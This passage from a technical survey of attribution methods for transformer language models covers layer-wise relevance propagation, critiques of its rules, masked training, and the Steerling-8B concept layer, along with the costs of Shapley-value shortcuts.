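"Film" now has a positive score, as it does under leave-one-out, because more attention to it would raise the output. But the totals sum to −0.91 instead of −2, because the attention weights received a relevance of −1 and only +0.09 reached the raw scores. Arras and colleagues defend this loss by comparing the softmax to a layer with a bias, since the softmax produces weights even when all its inputs are zero.

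### One modified backward pass

A program could apply these rules one layer at a time, and the early software did. Arras and colleagues prove that LRP and AttnLRP can instead use the automatic differentiation built into ordinary machine-learning software:

1. Run the model forward with its usual numbers, but mark some of them as constants. These are the standard deviations, the ratio of each activation function's output to its input and, for fixed-attention LRP, the attention weights.
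2. Compute the gradient of the target logit in the usual way. The software ignores any effect that passes through a constant.
3. Multiply each embedding entry by its gradient and add up the products for each token.

The proof for a linear layer is short. Suppose the relevance of each output is its value times its gradient, Rⱼ = zⱼgⱼ. By the chain rule, the gradient of input i is gᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼgⱼ. Multiplying both sides by zᵢ and replacing gⱼ with Rⱼ/zⱼ gives

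Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

which is the LRP rule with ε = 0. The program never carries out this division, so it doesn't need ε at all.

AttnLRP lets gradients flow through the attention weights. The program computes half of each product normally and treats the other half as a constant, which halves both gradients without changing the product's value. The softmax needs no change.

LRP is therefore gradient times input, computed on a copy of the model that has the same output but some parts frozen. It takes one forward and one backward pass, and its versions differ in which parts they freeze.

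### Finding the subject of a verb

To test these methods, Arras and colleagues used a task where grammar indicates which word should matter. They took about 29,000 Wikipedia sentences in which at least one noun of the opposite grammatical number stands between the subject and its verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". They scored each token's relevance to the logit of the verb form the model preferred minus the logit of the other form, then checked whether the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. The table gives the share of correctly predicted sentences in which the subject was in the top two.

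| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 77.5% | 64.1% | 70.5% | 77.9% | 88.4% | 88.5% |
| Fixed-attention LRP | 68.8% | 56.0% | 73.8% | 82.3% | 69.0% | 74.7% |
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 86.7% | 88.5% | 69.0% | 61.4% |
| Size of gradient | 77.5% | 55.5% | 59.2% | 57.9% | 28.3% | 27.5% |
| Gradient times input | 29.2% | 21.2% | 26.2% | 32.1% | 36.5% | 37.7% |
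| Random scores | 8.0% | 8.0% | 27.7% | 27.7% | 24.1% | 24.1% |

ALTI-Logit also holds attention fixed and divides up the logit, but it traces only the attention contributions back to the tokens and reports the feed-forward networks' contributions separately. Random scores do worse on BERT because its inputs average 30 tokens, compared with 11 for the other models.

Freezing parts of the model made a large difference. Plain gradient times input did little better than chance on GPT-2 and Llama, while both versions of LRP found the subject in most sentences. AttnLRP was better on BERT and Llama, and the version with fixed attention was better on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues can't yet explain this, since the architectures share most of their components.

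A model may rely on words besides the subject. In "these keys", the word "these" also shows that the verb should be plural, so a faithful explanation could rank it highly and score lower as a result. Another measure in the study required positive scores for the subject and zero or negative scores for every other token. Gradient times input scored 0.50 to 0.61 on this measure, where chance is 0.50, and all the other methods scored lower. Arras and colleagues concluded that the requirement was unsuitable.

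Labeling errors in a benchmark can also lower an attribution method's score. An earlier benchmark marked the first subject in the sentence as correct, even when it belonged to a different verb. Correcting these labels raised ALTI-Logit's mean reciprocal rank for the subject in GPT-2 small from about 0.60 to 0.81.

### Different scores for the same function

You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, show that AttnLRP's rule for products depends on the order of multiplication. With the inputs 2, 3 and 4 from before, the output of 24 splits as follows:

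| Order of calculation | x₁ = 2 | x₂ = 3 | x₃ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

In the first order, x₃ gets half of the 24 and the other two inputs share the rest. In the second, x₁ gets half. Both orders compute the same function, and leave-one-out gives every input 24 in either case.

You et al. then tested small networks that classify images of handwritten digits. The networks used attention without a softmax, so multiplying the queries by the keys first or the keys by the values first gives the same result. Two networks had the same weights but multiplied in different orders. AttnLRP's scores for the two had a correlation of only 0.79, while leave-one-out and integrated gradients each gave both networks identical scores. However, the integrated gradients scores had a correlation of −0.37 with the leave-one-out scores, so identical scores weren't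 necessarily useful.

The softmax in a standard transformer prevents this reordering, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the problem matters there. The softmax rule also has a similar weakness. Subtracting 1 from all three raw scores in the toy classifier changes neither the attention weights nor the output, but it changes the relevance scores in the AttnLRP example to −1.29, +0.08 and +0.30, so "good" loses most of its relevance.

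A defender of LRP could reply that the explanation should depend on the calculation the network performs. That is reasonable when two networks reach the same output by different reasoning, but not when they differ only in how a multiplication is grouped or in a constant that cancels out.

For BERT models that classify film reviews, You and colleagues measured how closely several methods agree with leave-one-out. The table gives the average correlation.

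| Method | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-attention LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |

Skipping the softmax more than doubled the agreement on short reviews but made almost no difference on long ones. You et al. suggest that the softmax rule goes wrong when the raw scores are large but similar. The attention weights are then nearly uniform, and the gradient at that point poorly predicts the effect of removing a token.

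The paper concludes that most of the rule's errors arise in the middle and later layers. On short reviews, skipping the softmax in only the last six of BERT's twelve layers gave a correlation of 0.55, while skipping it in only the first six gave 0.29. The results for long reviews are less clear. Skipping the softmax in the last two layers lowered the correlation to 0.20, and skipping it in the first seven raised the correlation to 0.30.

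Agreement with leave-one-out is also only one way to judge these methods. You et al. removed each token by blocking attention to it, and another baseline could have changed the results. They also compared the effects of removing the most relevant tokens first and removing the least relevant first. On this test, AttnLRP did slightly better than fixed attention on short reviews and worse on long ones.

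### Relevance lost to positions

The usual versions of LRP don't measure how much of a transformer's output depends on token positions. In models that add a position vector to each token embedding, the linear rule assigns part of the relevance to that vector, but standard methods count only the part assigned to the embedding. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) found that the omitted part made up 9% to 22% of the total relevance in three sizes of an image transformer.

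Many newer language models, including Llama, instead rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. Bakish and colleagues treat these rotations as inputs too. At every layer, their method takes the relevance that reaches each rotation and adds it to the score of the token at that position.

Bakish and colleagues motivate this with a two-token model that ignores the words, because its attention depends only on position and its values are the same for every word. Existing LRP rules give both tokens a score of zero, which they consider unfaithful. The zeros are correct as scores for the words, since replacing either word would leave the output unchanged, but wrong as scores for the positions, since blocking the first position would change the output.

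In tests that mask tokens in order of relevance, adding the positional part gave better results than AttnLRP alone, though often only slightly. For Llama 2 7B on film reviews, one measure rose from 0.779 to 0.796 and an error measure fell by 14.5%. For Llama 3 8B predicting the next token of Wikipedia text, the first measure rose from 0.559 to 0.562. The positional part alone did about as well as AttnLRP in most of the language tests.

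Bakish and colleagues add up only the positive contributions, so the combined scores no longer sum to the logit and can't show that a token counted against the prediction.

### Explaining failures on realistic benchmarks

Most of these tests use short texts and tasks that the models do well. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used AttnLRP to investigate mistakes that Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters made on standard benchmarks. They looked for the first wrong token in each answer and explained its logit minus the logit of a better token. A positive score means an input token favoured the mistake.

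To trace a failure back through the network's layers, Tan and colleagues needed a single point at which the answer went wrong. Four language models each proposed the first wrong token, and people checked the proposals on which at least two models agreed. Most failures were excluded, because a case was kept only if substituting a better token corrected the answer and the two tokens' logits differed by more than 1.

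| Benchmark | Task | Average input | Usable failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 54 tokens | 20.8% of 265 |
| GAIA2 | Multi-step work with software tools | 12,374 tokens | 17.0% of 300 |
| MATH | Mathematics | 116 tokens | 40.7% of 91 |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 169 tokens | 19.6% of 270 |

The usual obstacle was that no single replacement token could correct the answer. The results therefore apply to mistakes with one clear turning point and provide little evidence about mistakes that build up over many steps.

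Among the usable cases, the token scores alone were enough to identify a likely reason for most failures on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. The most common reason was that an important word received too little relevance. In one case, a user asked for a travel plan without commas, and the smallest model wrote a comma. The word "commas" in the instruction barely counted against this mistake, whereas it clearly did in the model with 4 billion parameters.

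When the token scores didn't help, Tan and colleagues traced relevance between the hidden states of different layers. One prompt told the model to repeat a request and then give its answer. After repeating the request, the model wrote "First", a word from the instruction, instead of the double bracket that should have opened the answer. The token scores showed strong evidence for both continuations. The trace showed that the bracket had more support at layer 16, but "First" overtook it in later layers.

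Many mathematical errors remained unexplained even then. After "(1.0175)²⁰ ≈ 1.4", one model wrote the digit 0 instead of 1. Every number it needed was in the text, so the mistake probably lay in how the network calculated the power. A score for each input token can't describe such a calculation, but Tan and colleagues suggest that tracing individual neurons might.

Two annotators judged whether the scores explained a failure, and they often disagreed. Before discussing the categories, they agreed on 71% of the IFEval cases, 50% of the MATH cases and 47% of the EvalPlus cases. After discussion, agreement on EvalPlus reached 88%. An annotator who says a word has "too little" relevance also assumes they know how much it should have, so this is partly a judgment of plausibility.

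Masking tokens gives firmer evidence. For 60 failures, Tan and colleagues masked the highest-ranked tokens until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with fixed-attention LRP and 3.7 with gradients. The top tokens clearly influenced the mistakes, although masking them didn't necessarily make the correct token the model's first choice. Tan and colleagues consider either version of LRP suitable for this purpose because their results were so close.

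Tan and colleagues also found that the scores became more negative in larger models, which they take as evidence that these models improve for the right reasons. Part of this shift follows from the method, because the scores roughly add up to the difference between the two logits and so must become more negative when a model starts to prefer the better token. A more informative result is that the instruction's own tokens began to count against the mistake.

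### The rules are choices

LRP uses quantities from inside the model, but the model doesn't determine how relevance is divided among the inputs. *Playing the Network Backward* describes a family of rules for linear layers that treat positive and negative contributions separately. One of them gives relevance only to inputs with positive contributions. In the example with outputs p and q, it would give all of p's relevance to a, so the totals would be 2.5 for a and 0.5 for b, compared with 3.5 and −0.5 under the earlier rule. Both pairs sum to 3, so conservation doesn't determine whether b counted for or against the output.

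Fixed-attention LRP scores also depend on where zero lies on the scale of token values. If a developer adds 2 to every value in the toy classifier and subtracts 2 at the end, the output stays the same for every text with at least one token, because the attention weights always sum to 1. The values are now −6, 4 and 2, and the modified backward pass gives −1.8, +0.8 and +1.0, with the remaining −2 assigned to the bias. "Film", which previously scored zero, now ranks above "good". These scores are also the Shapley values for a placeholder with a value of −2 on the original scale. LRP doesn't require the user to choose a baseline, but measuring contributions from zero has much the same effect as choosing one.

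*Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) states a related assumption of AttnLRP, that a neuron's relevance is proportional to its output. A neuron that outputs zero therefore gets no relevance, even if that zero was crucial to the prediction.

Suzuki and colleagues apply integrated gradients to whole attention and feed-forward blocks, so the scores for each block add up without special rules for operations such as the softmax or normalization. However, their method needs a baseline for every block and a way to reduce the change in a hidden state to one number, for which they use its length. In their tests on BERT, the baseline for the attention block strongly affected how well the separate scores matched those for the whole layer, while the baseline for the feed-forward block had little effect.

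Developers can also choose the rules by experiment. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), which applies LRP to transformers trained on biological data, selects the combination of rules that does best in a faithfulness test, separately for each architecture. This is more defensible than using one set of rules for every model, because the methods ranked so differently on GPT-2 and Llama. But the winning rules may have scored best partly by chance, so developers should measure their faithfulness again on new texts.

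## Models trained to make token relevance measurable

LRP, like SHAP, explains models trained only to predict. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that courts and hospitals should use models that people can understand directly, such as short lists of rules, instead of relying on such explanations.

Rudin's main reason is that an explanation can't match a black box everywhere. If it did, people could use the explanation and discard the black box. When an explanation is right 90% of the time, the user doesn't know which 10% is wrong. Even an explanation that reproduces the predictions may rely on different features from the black box. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Their model depended on race,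 and they accused COMPAS of depending on it too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race, so a model fitted to the scores could depend on race even if COMPAS doesn't. Three simple rules about age and past crimes predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS did.

This argument works best against explanations that try to imitate a whole model. A token score can be exactly right about something narrower, as in the three-token classifier, where the leave-one-out score of +1 for "good" is the effect of removing that word from that text. Rudin's claim that simple models usually match complex ones also concerns mainly structured data, such as tables of ages and arrests, and no known short list of rules can write an essay. Some developers of language models have therefore kept the large network but trained it so that certain questions about it have reliable answers.

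### Three conditions for a faithful score

Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, in February 2026. The announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), called it the first interpretable model that can trace any token it generates to its input, to human-readable concepts and to its training data. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes it as the largest publicly available language model of its kind. In their paper on the model, first published in June 2026, Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs set three conditions for scores that correctly describe what a model computes:

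- Nativeness: the variables that receive scores take part in computing the output logit ℓ_y.
- Agreement: for every intervention in a chosen family, |Δℓ_y − Δ̂ℓ_y| ≤ ξ. Here Δℓ_y is the change in the logit when someone carries out the intervention, Δ̂ℓ_y is the change that the scores predict in advance, and ξ is the permitted error.
- Validity: the interventions produce states that the model met in training, or for which its training explicitly prepared it.

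Whether scores meet the second condition depends on the family of interventions. In the toy classifier, "good" and "film" have leave-one-out scores of +1 and +2, which are correct for removing either word alone. Their sum predicts a fall of 3 when both are removed, but the output falls by 6, from −2 to −8. The Shapley values are about as far off, with a predicted fall of 3.02. But if every removed word is replaced by a placeholder that keeps the word's attention and has a value of 0, the scores of −2.4, +0.4 and 0 exactly predict the effect of removing any combination of words.

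Madsen and colleagues use the conditions to diagnose post-hoc methods. Gradients can fail the agreement condition, and SHAP can fail the validity condition because its reduced texts may be unlike those the model was trained on. They accept that post-hoc methods can succeed in a particular case, but object that ordinary training doesn't guarantee it.

### Selecting a rationale before predicting

Lei and colleagues tried a stricter design in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016). One network selects a few words of the text as a rationale, and a second network makes the prediction from those words alone. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (2022) writes the two steps as

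z = R(x), ŷ = C(x, z)

where x is the text, R is the selector and C is the predictor. The list z has a 1 for each token that the predictor receives and a 0 for each token it doesn't. Nobody marks the right words in advance. The networks learn together from the labels, with penalties for selecting many words or scattered ones. According to the survey *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022), Lei and colleagues' model performed about as well as one that used the full text, although it mostly kept no more than 30% of the words.

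The predictor can't use words it never receives, and it has only worked with reduced texts. This guarantee doesn't cover the selector, which reads the full text and provides no explanation of its choices. It could select "film" from every favourable review and "the" from every unfavourable one, and the predictor could learn this code. The predictions would then be accurate, but the rationales would be meaningless. The penalty on length would even encourage such a code, because it needs only one word per review.

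A rationale also contains less information than a set of scores, because it doesn't rank the selected words or show whether each one counted for or against the prediction. For an average long film review from the dispute over attention, a 30% rationale would still contain about 54 unranked tokens. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) points out that the original design also gives rationales only for a text's actual class, so it can't show the evidence for the other class.

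These models are also hard to train. Each word is either kept or dropped, so gradients can't pass through the choice in the usual way. The original method instead samples selections and reinforces those that lead to good predictions. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) warns that results from this method can vary widely because a text has so many possible selections. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) also lists the difficulty of training both networks from labels alone as a drawback of the design.

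The 2020 paper's own method, FRESH, separates choosing words from classifying the text. It chooses words using post-hoc scores from a first classifier, such as its attention weights, and then trains a second classifier on those words alone. The second classifier's predictions depend only on the chosen words, even if the scores didn't accurately reflect how the first classifier made its predictions.

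### Making a missing token familiar

Training a model on randomly masked text prepares it for the removal of any word, without fixing in advance which words count. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, trained RoBERTa classifiers this way. They left half the texts in each training batch complete. For each of the others, they drew a masking rate between 0% and 100% and masked that share of its tokens at random. RoBERTa's general training already includes masking, but only of about 15% of tokens, and later training on a task without masks may erase what the model learned about the mask symbol.

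Across 16 datasets, the new procedure did not reduce average performance on complete texts, though training took up to about twice as many passes through the data. With every token masked, the mask-trained classifiers did as well as always guessing the most common class, which is the best that can be expected when only the length of the text is left. Ordinary classifiers did worse. A statistical test of the networks' internal states also found that masked texts were consistently in-distribution only for the mask-trained models, except on a few datasets at 100% masking.

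Madsen, Reddy and Chandar then used these models to test attribution methods. They masked the highest-ranked tokens, recalculated the scores, and repeated this until every token was masked. Masking tokens in the order of a good ranking should reduce performance faster than masking them at random. The table shows the area between the two performance curves in percent. Higher is better, and a negative number means the ranking did worse than random.

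| Score | Short film reviews | Synthetic reasoning task |
|---|---|---|
| Size of gradient | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Gradient times input | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Leave-one-out | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Leave-one-out without signs | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Search for the most damaging order | 56.4 | 41.1 |

Leave-one-out did very well on film reviews, but much of its lead came from the signs of its scores. With signed scores, a method can mask the words that support the prediction first, which pushes the model toward the opposite class. Without signs, leave-one-out was only slightly better than gradient magnitude. The test also favours leave-one-out because both measure the effect of masking. The search in the last row optimizes the test result directly.

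The study does not compare its models with ordinary classifiers, because the test would be invalid for models that were not trained on masked text. It is therefore stronger evidence that masked training makes explanations testable than that it makes them more faithful. The test measures the model that a developer will deploy, whereas some earlier tests required retraining the model after removing words and so measured a different one.

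### How Steerling-8B scores tokens

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, trained from the start to reconstruct masked tokens. To write, it starts with a block of 64 masks and replaces them one at a time. When the developers of LLaDA, an earlier diffusion model, trained it to follow instructions, they masked only the answers. Guide Labs borrowed much of their procedure but masked the instructions too, so that Steerling-8B would also be trained on masks in the user's text.

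Heavy masking lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. During the main training run, the typical share of masked tokens rose toward 80%, and the score began to fall about halfway through. A shorter second stage with evenly varied masking and a better mix of data raised the score from 29.8% to 46.4%.

This training gives the model a familiar input for "token absent", but it doesn't produce token scores. Although Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs define relevance by masking a token, they compute the scores with integrated gradients, using the mask's embedding as the baseline. The model was trained only on the two ends of the path from the mask to the token, because the training texts contained tokens and masks but no embeddings between them. Madsen and colleagues nevertheless describe the whole path as states on which the model was trained.

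The formula in the paper also doesn't specify whether one token moves along the path or all of them do. If only one moves, its score equals the effect of masking it, which two runs of the model would give more simply. If all move together, as is usual for integrated gradients, the scores sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the full text and a fully masked one, and a single score need not match the effect of masking that token. The RoBERTa results suggest that direct masking would make better use of the training, since leave-one-out beat integrated gradients on film reviews and equalled it on the other task. All four interpretability metrics in the Guide Labs paper concern concepts, so they provide no evidence of how faithful the token scores are.

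### Concepts that add up to the logit

Steerling's concept scores come directly from the forward pass. Just before the output layer, a concept layer divides the final hidden state h into three parts:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, is a weighted sum of the embeddings of 33,732 named concepts. Each weight, or activation, lies between 0 and 1. The second part, û, is a similar sum over about 100,000 further concepts that the model learns without labels, and ε is the remainder. The logit of token y is the dot product of h̄ with that token's output vector W_y, so it splits in the same way:

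ℓ_y = Σᵢ kᵢ(KᵢᵀW_y) + Σⱼ uⱼ(UⱼᵀW_y) + εᵀW_y

Here kᵢ and Kᵢ are the activation and embedding of a named concept, and uⱼ and Uⱼ are those of an unnamed one. If the concept "sports" has an activation of 0.8 and its embedding has a dot product of 2.5 with the output vector for "goal", it contributes 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 to the logit of "goal". Setting its activation to zero lowers that logit by exactly 2, provided nothing else changes.

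The three parts always add up to h because the remainder is defined as h − k̂ − û. The sum would be just as exact if random vectors replaced the concept embeddings, and recalculating the remainder after an edit would cancel the edit. The exact sum is therefore not evidence that the model relies on its concepts.

That has to come from training. Guide Labs trained the named concepts to match labels on the text and the unnamed ones to account for the rest of the hidden state. They also randomly dropped parts of the remainder, which neither kind of concept captured, so that the model would depend on it less. In the final base model, the concept terms made up 87.6% of the total size of the three terms in the logit. This figure combines named and unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction a reader could put into words.

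### When an exact score has the wrong label

Madsen and colleagues add two conditions for concepts. The labels must accurately describe what the variables encode, and the concepts must cover a minimum share of the prediction. In their example, a variable labelled "sports" also carries information about gender. Its score correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the variable, but the label is incomplete. In a hiring model, a reader could mistake the effect of gender for the effect of an interest in sports.

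Guide Labs used language models to tag samples of text, group the tags and name the groups. In a blind test of 34 concepts, people rated how well each name fitted the words most typical of the texts with that concept. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. These ratings are evidence that the names describe the groups of texts, but not that they describe what the network's variables encode. For that, Guide Labs relies on a language model, which compared each concept's name with the output tokens the concept promotes most and gave an average rating of 3.77 out of 5.

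A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether editing the concepts could correct the model's mistakes. They gave Steerling-8B short descriptions of patients and checked whether it recognized urgent cases. It missed 85 of the 132 hazards in the descriptions written by a doctor. For each case, they then changed the activations of the 20 concepts most associated with that type of hazard.

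| Concepts set to zero | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Associated with the hazard | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

Of five fixed levels from 0 to 1, setting the hazard concepts to zero worked best, although their labels suggest that higher levels should help the model recognize hazards. Setting each concept to a high value taken from cases the model had detected corrected slightly more cases (19 of 85), but lost 24 of 47 detections. Both edits corrected fewer cases than setting random concepts to zero. Basu and colleagues blame the sparsity of the concept layer, where 99.92% of activations were below 0.01. But that leaves about 27 of 33,732 concepts active, close to the 32 that the design uses for each token, so sparsity alone isn't a fault.

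The study has other weaknesses. Only about 8% of the concepts concern medicine, and Basu and colleagues used a keyword search to judge whether each answer recognized the hazard. They also generated the original answers with random sampling, so some would probably have changed without any edit. Even so, if the labels had identified what drove these answers, the relevant concepts should have done better than random ones.

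Guide Labs steers the model differently, by adding a concept's direction to the hidden states in several layers. In its own tests, this made generated text express the chosen concept more strongly than a written instruction did, but also made the text less fluent.

### Cost and performance

The developer ran all the tests in this part. The concept layer makes up 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. If the set of concepts stays fixed, this share shrinks as models grow, from about 89% in a model with 10 million parameters to a projected 1% or less in the largest models.

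Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The table shows average benchmark scores in percent before and after training to follow instructions. The two columns use different sets of benchmarks.

| Model | Base version | Instruction version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
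| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The paper describes Steerling's base model as within about 10% of the other models on average. That is fair given their mean of 57.8, but Steerling is much further behind the best of them. The gap is larger among the instruction versions, where Steerling's average is 26% below the others' mean of 45.4. The models differ in training data and compute, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of interpretability on performance.

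A second experiment comes closer. Guide Labs trained next-token and diffusion models with and without the concept layer, across three orders of magnitude of compute. They found that the layer shifted the relation between compute and performance by a small, fixed amount, so the penalty did not grow with scale. The fit to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72 (lower is better). All four concept metrics also improved with compute.

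The models with the concept layer improved faster as compute grew. The paper doesn't count this as an advantage, because the large set of concepts puts the smallest models at a disadvantage, which makes the later improvement look steeper. The experiment also measures only how much the concept layer hurts performance. The token scores also need training on masks, and how much that hurts performance is unclear because the loss of a diffusion model isn't directly comparable with that of a next-token model.

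### Chosen questions and existing models

According to Madsen and colleagues (2024), supporters of post-hoc explanation consider such constraints unnecessary and too restrictive for competitive performance. Steerling-8B is some evidence against the second point, although its instruction version lags well behind. The guarantees also cover only the questions the developers planned for, which is a harder objection to answer. Guide Labs accepts this and calls inherent interpretability "a targeted guarantee", not a claim about every neuron or attention head. Training with masks prepares a model for questions about missing tokens, but it wouldn't explain how a model miscalculated a power, as in the mathematical errors that LRP's token scores left unexplained.

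These designs also can't explain a model that is already in use. Training it further with masks would change it, so the new scores would describe the changed model. Someone who wants to know why the original model rejected a job application last year would still need a post-hoc method.

For models that predict the next token, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar suggest that developers could mask random input tokens while keeping the same goal, perhaps as an extra training stage for existing models. They expect this to be harder than for RoBERTa and leave it to future work.

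## The cost of each method and learned shortcuts

Masked training and concept layers add most of their computation once, during training. Post-hoc methods add computation for every text they explain, ranging from almost none to an infeasible amount. The table shows how much the main methods need for a text of d tokens, in addition to the run that produced the output.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Access |
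|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 2ᵈ | 0 | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP and other sampling | Tens to thousands | 0 | Outputs |
| Leave-one-out | d | 0 | Outputs |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 | 20 to 300 | Full model |
| Gradient times input, LRP | 1 | 1 | Full model |
| Attention weights | 0, if the software kept them | 0 | Attention weights |

Exact Shapley values are feasible only for very short texts, because each extra token doubles the number of coalitions. Sampling takes much less computation but is still slow. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) gives an average of 3.47 seconds per text for sampled Shapley values on an A100, a data-centre GPU, which is over 150 times as long as one forward pass of the BERT model. At that rate, one GPU would need about 40 days to score a million texts.

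Runs differ in how many forward passes they need. If the user fixes the answer in advance, a single pass gives the probability of every token in it. Generating a new answer of 200 tokens takes 200 passes, although each pass after the first processes only one new token.

Gradients and LRP need few passes but more memory, because the software has to keep intermediate results from every layer for the backward pass. Ordinary generation can discard most of these results.

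Attention weights take almost no computation to read, but the software may not have stored them. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads. For a text of 10,000 tokens, each head has a table of 100 million weights, and the tables together would take up about 200 gigabytes. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, point out that efficient programs such as FlashAttention therefore compute the weights as needed and never store the full tables. A user can still recompute the relevant rows from saved hidden states. For a 100-token answer, those rows are about 1% of each table.

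Commercial interfaces don't give customers gradients or attention weights, so customers can only use the methods in the first three rows of the table. If the interface doesn't return probabilities either, they have to pay to generate a new answer for each coalition.

### Smaller games for SHAP

Scoring larger units of text reduces computation. Naudot and colleagues tested their SHAP variants on prompts that list a patient's symptoms and ask for the likely disease, treating each symptom as one player. Ten symptoms have 1,024 coalitions, however many tokens they contain. But the scores don't distinguish between the words within a symptom.

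Storing the model's answers saves runs as well as making the scores add up. Without storage, a program runs the model on two texts for every marginal contribution, which takes n · 2ⁿ calls for n units, or 10,240 for ten symptoms. If it stores and reuses the answer for each coalition, it needs only 2ⁿ calls, or 1,024. This number still doubles with each additional unit.

A sliding window avoids this doubling. The program takes w neighbouring units, computes their Shapley values while every other unit stays in the text, and moves the window along by one unit. Each unit's score is its average over the windows that contain it. This takes at most 2ʷ(n − w + 1) calls, so 20 units with a window of three need 144 calls instead of over a million. A window of one gives leave-one-out, and a window as long as the text gives the full Shapley values.

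The three-token classifier shows what the window leaves out. With a window of two, the program first scores "not" and "good" while "film" is present, then "good" and "film" while "not" is present:

| Window | not | good | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not good" | −2.79 | +0.79 | – |
| "good film" | – | +2.50 | +3.50 |
| Average | −2.79 | +1.64 | +3.50 |
| Shapley value | −5.02 | +1.76 | +1.26 |

The averages sum to about +2.36, although the output is −2. "Film" gets nearly three times its Shapley value because its only window also contains "not", the word it dilutes. Naudot and colleagues show that sliding windows can violate both efficiency and symmetry, though a token that never changes the output still scores zero. Windows also miss redundancy between distant words. If "awful" and "dreadful" are each enough to decide the label, both still score zero if they never share a window.

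Naudot and colleagues tested the shortcuts on gpt-4.1-mini through OpenAI's interface, with four to ten symptoms per prompt. They used cosine similarity to compare each shortcut's scores with those of the full calculation without stored answers. Stored answers gave the most consistent similarity across prompt lengths, leave-one-out fluctuated most, and a window of three fell in between. Running time grew exponentially for the full calculation, with or without stored answers, and roughly linearly for leave-one-out and the window.

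These results are weak evidence that the shortcuts rank symptoms correctly. The reference scores came from randomly sampled answers, so repeating the calculation would have changed them. Also, when most scores are positive, cosine similarity can be high even if the rankings differ. For example, the scores 3, 2, 1 and 1, 2, 3 rank three symptoms in opposite orders but have a similarity of 0.71.

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) makes exact Shapley values practical by computing them for a simple predictor. The method stores each context token with an embedding of the words before it. To explain a token of the answer, it finds the stored entries whose preceding words are most similar and takes a vote among their tokens. A coalition's value is 1 if the vote favours the token that the model generated, and 0 otherwise. An algorithm can then compute all the Shapley values in time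 that grows with the square of the number of tokens.

The values are exact for the vote, but the language model doesn't use this vote to produce its answer. Removing a token from the game deletes a stored entry and leaves the model's input unchanged. The formula also gives positive scores only to context tokens identical to the one in the answer. This suits a user who wants to find where a name or a year came from, and Xiao and colleagues report accuracy gains of 11% to 23% on two benchmarks. But if the context contains "not good" and the model answers "bad", neither context word can get a positive score.

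### Training a network to predict Shapley values

Instead of shrinking the game, a developer can train a second network, called an explainer, to predict its result. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, do this without computing any correct Shapley values for training. Their procedure repeats four steps:

1. Draw an input, a class and a coalition S, using KernelSHAP's weights for the coalition.
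2. Let the explainer predict a score for every feature of the input.
3. Add the same amount to every score so that they sum to v(D) − v(∅).
4. Run the model on the reduced input and adjust the explainer to lower (v(S) − v(∅) − Σφᵢ)², where the sum covers the features in S.

This method uses KernelSHAP's regression, but it fits one network to many inputs instead of separate scores to each input. With enough data, the best fit of a flexible enough network gives the exact Shapley values.

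Jethani and colleagues prove that the correction in the third step never moves the scores further from the true values overall, though it can make a single score worse. Suppose an explainer predicts −4, +2 and +1 for "not good film". These scores sum to −1 instead of −2, so the correction lowers each by a third. The total squared error falls, but the score of "film" drops to 0.67, further from its true value of 1.26.

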